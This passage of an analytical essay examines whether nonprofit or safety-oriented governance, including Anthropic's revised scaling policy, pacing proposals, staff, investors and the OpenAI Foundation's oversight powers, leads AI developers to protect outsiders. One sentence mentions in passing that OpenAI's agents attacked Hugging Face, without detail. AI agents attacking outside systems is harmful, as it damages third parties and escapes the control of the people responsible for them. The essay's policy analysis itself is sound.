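Anthropic once promised to accept the penalty for caution. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The danger to the world depends on several developers, and if one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

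The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps an appendix on competitors and still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead, though it may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that the risk is contained, in which case it will match them.

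In the example, the developer that counts a tenth of the outside harm behaves much like this. It is careful when its rival is, and not otherwise. The exception for a significant lead also fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that the leading team can be as careful as its lead allows.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim than the example supports. It says that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, whereas in the example one careful developer lowers the risk slightly, from 10% to 8.4%. Anthropic's claim is true only if restraint makes the rivals more dangerous. If losing the careful developer's research raised the risk posed by a fast winner from 10% to more than 12%, restraint would push the total risk above 10%. That could happen, but Anthropic gives no estimate of how much its rivals' safety depends on its own work. It also has an obvious interest in concluding that it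 should keep going.

Competition was one of several reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the accompanying announcement that its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the standard of protecting models against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

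The announcement also contains evidence against the race models. Anthropic says that in May 2025 it put in place the protections its policy required, at reasonable cost and without waiting for others. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. A developer can apparently take cheap precautions by itself and even be copied. Anthropic gave up the promise that might have become expensive, and it did so before rivals had forced it to. The policy says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The change is therefore evidence of the penalty a safety-minded company expected, and nobody has yet measured the penalty itself.

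### Asking everyone to slow down

On 12 September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He proposed three steps:

1. companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress; and
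3. democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and the other two require others to agree. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed and would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, though he thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, that President Trump refused, and that Chinese reaction was hostile.

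Critics suspected that the call was self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that it came from the company winning the race, as it prepared to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that the rules would protect established developers from new ones. In the example, a pact raises each developer's payoff from 40 to 48, so even selfish developers would want one, and their support doesn't prove that they care about outsiders. But outsiders gain far more from the pact than the developers do, so a selfish motive is no reason to reject it. The objection about newcomers is more serious, because developers could also use a pact to set prices and limit entry.

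Competition law makes an agreement to slow down risky. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat one as competitors restricting output or innovation, which US antitrust law forbids, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A slowdown would mostly benefit outsiders, but antitrust law exists largely to protect buyers, who lose when better models arrive late.

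A pact would also tempt its members to cheat. In the example, a developer that secretly goes fast while the other keeps to the pact gets 71.6 rather than 48. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down, according to Fortune (2026). Evaluators inside each company could verify the pace. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Tan's analysis suggests that verification makes a race less intense while everyone is far from the finish, but can set off a sprint when a developer learns that its rival is about to win.

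On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had released four new models since mid-October.

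Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it will not use a new frontier model to improve the next one for 14 days after training ends. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. Anthropic's own wait is only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it thinks everyone should observe, but it is still more restraint than the simple race models predict.

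Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. But the essay also said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it used to buy, and Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell that day. Investors may therefore have been reacting to Claude's abilities rather than to the delay.

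Anthropic is a for-profit company, so its restraint does not show that nonprofit status leads to restraint. It could withstand the delay partly because it was near the front of the race and had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. A pure nonprofit could not have raised money that way, and it might have lost its place in the race by waiting six weeks. Any loss to Anthropic from waiting will become visible only when the delayed model reaches customers.

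## Could anyone other than customers make a safety-minded form work?

A nonprofit needs money and talented staff to compete, even if customers don't reward its caution. Donors, employees and investors supply these, and some of them care more about outsiders than the average customer does. If they give enough, they make up the careful nonprofit's losses, contrary to the sceptical argument. The nonprofit form might also protect outsiders even if nobody rewards the developer for its caution, as long as the form makes managers take precautions and the developer earns enough to pay for them.

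### What donors can give

Donors are the people most likely to pay for strangers' safety, since many already pay for strangers' food and medicine. But OpenAI turned to investors because donations fell short, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein recount. Giving USA estimates that Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024. A nonprofit would have needed nearly 14% of that to match the $81.3 billion from Anthropic's share sale.

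A smaller gift can buy influence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected to do more good through the partnership than through the money. A board seat partly solves Ellman's problem that a donor cannot tell what her gift changed, because a director can see how the organisation spends its money. But in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times as much, which left a $30 million donor with little bargaining power.

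Founders can be donors too. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Dario Amodei has about 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $27 billion at the opening price, and under the pledge he would keep about $5.5 billion of that.

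In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, the pledge resembles a weak nondistribution constraint, since it leaves him only 20 cents of each extra dollar of profit to spend on himself. But he may value what his charities could do with the other 80 cents just as much, in which case the pledge does nothing to reduce his reasons for wanting a profit. The charitable aims of OpenAI's Foundation likewise don't reduce its reasons for wanting OpenAI to profit. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work on resilience to AI, and its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so it can give more away if OpenAI grows faster.

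### Staff who work for a purpose

Hwang and Lund make the best case for employees as a source of support, in what they call purposeful enterprise theory. An ordinary company relies on shareholders' votes and share-linked pay to keep its managers working in its interest. A nonprofit has neither, but Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose people believe in can partly replace them. It guides managers on what to put first when their aims conflict, makes people work harder, and gives staff a reason to object when the leaders stray from it.

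On this theory, the nondistribution constraint reassures employees as well as customers. An engineer who stays late to improve a safety test knows that shareholders won't pocket the profit from her work. She may therefore accept lower pay, and the nonprofit also saves what it would have paid to shareholders. Hwang and Lund concede that nonprofits pay more for capital, and they expect businesses that need a lot of capital to choose a mixed structure.

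Employees have less reason than customers to free ride. An engineer who takes a pay cut to join a safety-minded developer does little to reduce the risk, but she gets a job she is proud of, which she cannot get by leaving the sacrifice to others.

OpenAI's early years partly support the theory. Hwang and Lund credit its mission with drawing researchers away from better-paid jobs at Google and Facebook. But a researcher who accepted less than he could earn elsewhere could still be expensive for a charity. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that OpenAI, then still a pure nonprofit, had paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. He said he had turned down offers several times as large.

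A developer with 3,000 staff, paid an average of $700,000 a year, would save $420 million a year if it could pay them all 20% less. That would fund a lot of testing, but it is only a little more than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Hiring the scarcest researchers may matter more than cutting the total wage bill, since a developer that can't afford to hire them will fall behind.

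Staff retention figures are harder to interpret. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's staff stayed at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If they stay because of Anthropic's mission, this is the kind of advantage Hwang and Lund describe. But the figure for Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, was 78%. Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay, because its shares were rising fast and people who leave early give up the shares they have not yet earned.

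Hwang and Lund also cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which linked a clear sense of purpose to better financial results. The study also measured stock market performance, so the firms had shareholders. For-profit developers can apparently benefit from a purpose too, though Hwang and Lund think staff believe a nonprofit more readily.

A harder question for the theory is why people join an AI developer. Some want to prevent a catastrophe, and others want to build the most capable system in the world. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that even engineers who worry about the risks like to work at the cutting edge. A nonprofit that fell behind because of its precautions could therefore lose staff who were not seeking higher pay.

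Staff have sometimes used their influence on behalf of outsiders. In 2018 Google, a for-profit company, said it would not renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. Hwang and Lund describe a less successful attempt the same year, when more than 450 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling face-recognition software to the police and it refused. They take the refusal as a sign that employees can achieve little in a for-profit company when their demands cost it money, but Google's decision is evidence against this.

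Shares can also keep staff quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked developers not to punish people who disclose risks. Some worried employees leave instead. CBS News reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that the leading developers were doing too little about it. His warning may have helped outsiders, but a developer whose most worried staff leave has fewer people inside to argue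 for caution.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI's executives told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. Helen Toner, a director, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By Monday, 20 November, 730 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

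Hwang and Lund treat this as a success for their theory. They think the directors acted out of wounded pride, and employees who believed in the mission stopped them from wrecking it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey, treats the same events as a warning. OpenAI had limited its investors' power, but it had also given shares to its staff and depended on Microsoft for computing. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders" because they stand to gain from future profits and the company can't do without them. On this reading, the nonprofit kept shareholders off its board but was still vulnerable to pressure from employees, who wanted much the same thing as shareholders.

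The staff had a financial reason to sign the letter, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed if Altman had stayed away. But people who thought Altman was good for the mission, or who were simply loyal to him, would have signed it too. We therefore can't tell from the letter how much the staff cared about outsiders. For that, we would need a case in which protecting outsiders clearly lowered the value of the staff's shares.

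The episode is discouraging for a nonprofit developer even if the staff's motives were good. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not use it against people who were able to leave together. Staff at a pure nonprofit that gave them no shares would have one less reason to revolt, but they could still leave for a rival.

### Investors who accept less

Some investors will accept lower returns to benefit strangers. Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact Investing*, compared ordinary venture capital funds with funds that also pursue a social goal. They estimated that investors accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year lower to invest in the social funds. If a developer could raise $10 billion on those terms, its investors would give up $250 million to $370 million a year in expected returns for its good conduct.

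Safety-minded investors helped Anthropic at the start. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds research on existential risk, led its first investment round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent supporter of effective altruism, led the second, of $580 million, in 2022. Without them, Anthropic might never have become a leading AI developer. But the two rounds together were less than 1% of what it raised from the public in November 2026.

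A company with widely held shares cannot rely on its shareholders to protect its precautions, even if many of them care about safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why with an argument from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a careful company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by dropping its precautions offers $110. A woman with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would happily give up $5,000 to keep the precautions, but there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide the outcome. Holding on to them is therefore worth only 50 cents to her, so she sells, and the other shareholders do too. Directors who want to keep their jobs will therefore drop the precautions before a bidder can, a result Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift".

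If the same shareholders instead vote on whether to drop the precautions, the woman's vote is just as unlikely to matter, but now her $1,000 depends on it too. She gives up the money only if her vote saves the precautions, so she compares $1,000 with $5,000 and votes to keep them. Shareholders who would individually sell out a careful company might therefore vote to protect it. Anthropic's public shareholders have had little chance to show which they would do, and the founders can outvote them on general matters.

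Investors bought Anthropic's shares after its filing warned that the company's structure could lead to decisions against their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times. This shows that investors will tolerate a safety-minded structure at the right price, but not that they value it. They may expect the company to make such decisions rarely, or think that its growth will more than make up for them.

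### Guardians who can overrule investors

Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that both investors and people who care about the mission should be wary of companies that take billions from investors and then let self-appointed "guardians" decide how much profit to give up. Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, harming both the investors and the mission.

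They found only one example outside AI. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions in market value. The board's decision cost investors a great deal, and it also led Unilever to give the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream the following year.

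Fried and Reiter say much the same happened at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, lost their seats, and may have made OpenAI less safe, since some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is better protected because it has a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of stockholders end the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it chose.

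Two failures are a small sample, and they may support a different lesson. The OpenAI board gave the staff almost no explanation for the dismissal and had no replacement they would accept. A better-prepared board might have won. A loss to investors also doesn't mean that a guardian has failed. If OpenAI was worth $86 billion, destroying it would have benefited society overall as long as this lowered the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by more than about 1.7 percentage points. It probably wouldn't have lowered the risk, because the same people would have continued the same work at Microsoft. That is a good objection to what the board did in 2023, but it doesn't apply to a guardian that only delays one release.

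Guardians have also held power over investors at some companies for decades without a disaster. In Denmark, foundations control companies that make up more than 70% of the value of the stock market, according to Hwang and Lund. The largest is the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose foundation has a little over a quarter of the shares and about three-quarters of the votes. But one of that foundation's stated purposes is to give the business a stable basis, so it seldom has cause to fight the other shareholders. The Danish record shows that investors can accept a guardian they can't remove, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept one whose job is to block profitable activities.

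The kill switch makes that job harder. Investors have no reason to dismiss a guardian whose precautions cost them little, so they would use the switch when the precautions were expensive. But outsiders may most need a guardian when the profitable choice is dangerous. Fried and Reiter described the switch before Anthropic went public. If votes on using it are now counted as they are on general company matters, public investors could not use it without the founders. The trust would then be safer from the market but more dependent on those seven people, who run or helped to build the business.

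### Restraint without a reward

A developer might also protect outsiders because its rules require it. The nondistribution constraint removes one motive for cutting safety, but any duty to outsiders has to come from the organisation's purpose. Hwang and Lund explain that nonprofit directors, unlike company directors, have a legal duty to carry out the mission. The directors of a nonprofit that existed to advance AI research, rather than to prevent AI catastrophes, would be doing their duty if they spent every spare dollar on a more capable system. OpenAI's purpose, according to a 2020 document quoted in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In 2023, people who wanted to slow AI development and people who wanted to speed it up both appealed to that purpose.

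*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) questions whether the nondistribution constraint improves conduct even towards customers. It argues that nonprofit managers want income and leisure like anyone else, and that poor quality saves work as well as money, so nonprofits and for-profits alike will cheat. Customers can't use the nonprofit form as a sign of quality either, because dishonest providers can adopt it as easily as honest ones.

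In the invented example, the nonprofit founder avoided the hidden cuts because they took effort worth 7 and the saving was worth only 6 to her. But skipping a month of safety tests saves work. If the cuts spared her effort worth 3, she would gain 9 by making them, and the nonprofit would be as careless as its rival. Her conscience, which the article's account of managers leaves out, or someone else with the power to block the cuts could still hold her back. If the article is right, a nonprofit would have no advantage even in the qualities that customers want for themselves, so the case against nonprofits is stronger than the sceptical argument claims. The hospital and credit union studies that Warren collected are evidence against so general a conclusion.

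Someone also has to pay for the restraint. In the example, when competition drove prices down to cost, a careless developer could charge 57 while the careful one had to charge 60. The careful one could close the gap if its staff accepted pay cuts that lowered its costs by 5%, or if its product was good enough that customers would pay 3 more for it. Without either, it could keep its good rules only until its savings ran out.

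Nonprofits can often survive on very little money. Hwang and Lund cite a 2025 study of American hospitals in which 0.9% of for-profits closed each year, and the nonprofit rate was 0.7 percentage points lower. But hospitals don't have to buy a new generation of computers every year to keep up with competitors. It isn't clear that even the leading AI developers have profits to spare. A headline on NDTV Profit's website put Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion, though accounting charges may explain much of that.

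### What the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can do

When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it accept 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who had opposed the original plan, gives the most useful account of them in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The conditions require the directors of OpenAI's business to consider only the mission, not the shareholders, on questions of safety and security. They also let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

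As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the prospectus, Anthropic's trust has no comparable veto. It acts by choosing directors and cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It has four of the seven board seats, but according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated digest of a CTV News report, it chooses only three of those directors freely and needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth. The founders are likely to control that committee, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on it.

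| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Appoints all of them | Elects four of seven, one with a committee's consent |
| Stopping a release | Yes, through its safety committee | Only through the directors it chooses |
| Financial stake | 26% when the 2025 deal closed, and a warrant | None |
| Investors' power over it | A two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year | A large majority could end the trust, as Fried and Reiter described it |
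| Who can enforce its duties | State attorneys general | Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing stockholders |

OpenAI's investors do have some protection, then, although Fried and Reiter call its guardians fully insulated. That protection would be hard to use. Shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the shares when the deal closed, so if the Foundation voted against them, holders of about 90% of those shares would have had to vote together to remove anyone.

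The Foundation's stake has mixed effects. If stopping a release costs OpenAI's shareholders $10 billion, the Foundation loses about $2.6 billion, so it may think carefully before intervening. Not For Private Gain is more critical of the warrant, because a payout that depends on a soaring share price gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. Anthropic's trustees do not have this incentive.

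Both structures rely on a few busy people. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so they were supervising themselves. According to 80,000 Hours, the safety committee then consisted of four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer it interviewed, thought they might lack the nerve to block a product worth billions. KSL reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Anthropic has announced that its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

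People who might be hurt in a catastrophe cannot sue the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trustees for doing too little. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can act for the public. They meet senior executives every quarter, and OpenAI must notify them 21 days before any deal that would weaken the Foundation's powers. At Anthropic, the company and its larger stockholders can sue the trustees, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Stockholders may well sue a trustee who costs them money, but they have little reason to sue one who allows a dangerous but profitable product.

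There is no public record of either body overruling its company. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said in 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had dealt with certain risks. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems announced the decision, and *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes it to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The published accounts do not mention the committee. Anthropic's trust has chosen directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but is not known to have removed one.

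A veto can work without being used, because managers may not propose a release they expect the committee to stop. The Astra decision could be an example. But the committee's proceedings are confidential, so the public cannot distinguish a committee that everyone respects from one that never objects.

Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, doubts that these structures make much difference. When the Pentagon made demands of both companies in early 2026, OpenAI did not visibly resist, while Anthropic did, despite having less elaborate safeguards. He attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader, but two companies in one dispute are too few to rule out other explanations, such as what each stood to lose. Goldblatt also thinks the public benefit corporation works backwards at OpenAI. The form is meant to protect directors who sacrifice profit for the public good,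 but because OpenAI began with a public mission, it protects directors who sacrifice that mission for profit. He still sees some use in the structures, because they make failures visible and attach consequences to them, so that governments can respond.

### Does ownership change how much harm outsiders suffer?

In other industries, organisations with many kinds of owner have harmed outsiders, but few studies directly compare the harm done by nonprofits and for-profits. The closest large comparison is between government-owned and private plants. A city that runs a power station has no shareholders to pay, so the station operates under something like a nondistribution constraint, and its smoke falls on neighbours as a private station's would.

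*When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compares publicly and privately owned facilities in the US, using records from 2000 to 2011 for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals. After allowing for other differences, the public facilities were about 9% more likely to break the Clean Air Act and about 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine the public plants that broke the rules. Konisky and Teodoro think this is because politicians dislike raising local bills to pay for compliance, and one arm of government is reluctant to punish another. The study counts violations rather than tonnes of pollution, and it covers government-owned facilities, not charities. But it is strong evidence that having no owners to enrich doesn't by itself make an organisation protect its neighbours.

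Rural electric cooperatives in the United States are closer to Hansmann's commercial nonprofits, since their customers own them and receive any surplus. They have long relied more on coal than the rest of the industry, partly because many were building plants when a 1978 federal law discouraged new gas plants. But the customers who control the cooperatives have mostly wanted cheap electricity, and people who live downwind of the plants have no vote in the decisions.

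American nuclear power went through the opposite change, towards a stronger profit motive. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which kept whatever they earned from selling electricity. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety records at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for a fault, so the new owners gained from preventing faults. Government inspectors also watched both groups. An AI system, by contrast, still works if its developer skips tests for dangerous capabilities, and no inspector has comparable power over AI developers.

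The kind of investor may also matter. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, 2020) examines American companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies polluted less than comparable companies listed on the stock market, and regulators penalised them less often. Private companies backed by investment funds did no better than the listed ones. All were for-profit, so a founder who answers to no outside investors may sometimes restrain a company without a nonprofit controlling it. The comparison can't show that listing a company makes it pollute more, because owners who care about their neighbours may also be more likely to keep their companies private.

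Studies of foundation-owned companies, mostly in Europe, are the most favourable to the structures OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these companies generally perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on social harm, but it suggests that they cause no more than ordinary companies, and possibly less. Selection is again a worry, since owners who give their companies to charitable foundations probably ran them considerately before. These foundations have also rarely had to choose between keeping up with a rival and protecting people who will never buy anything from their companies.
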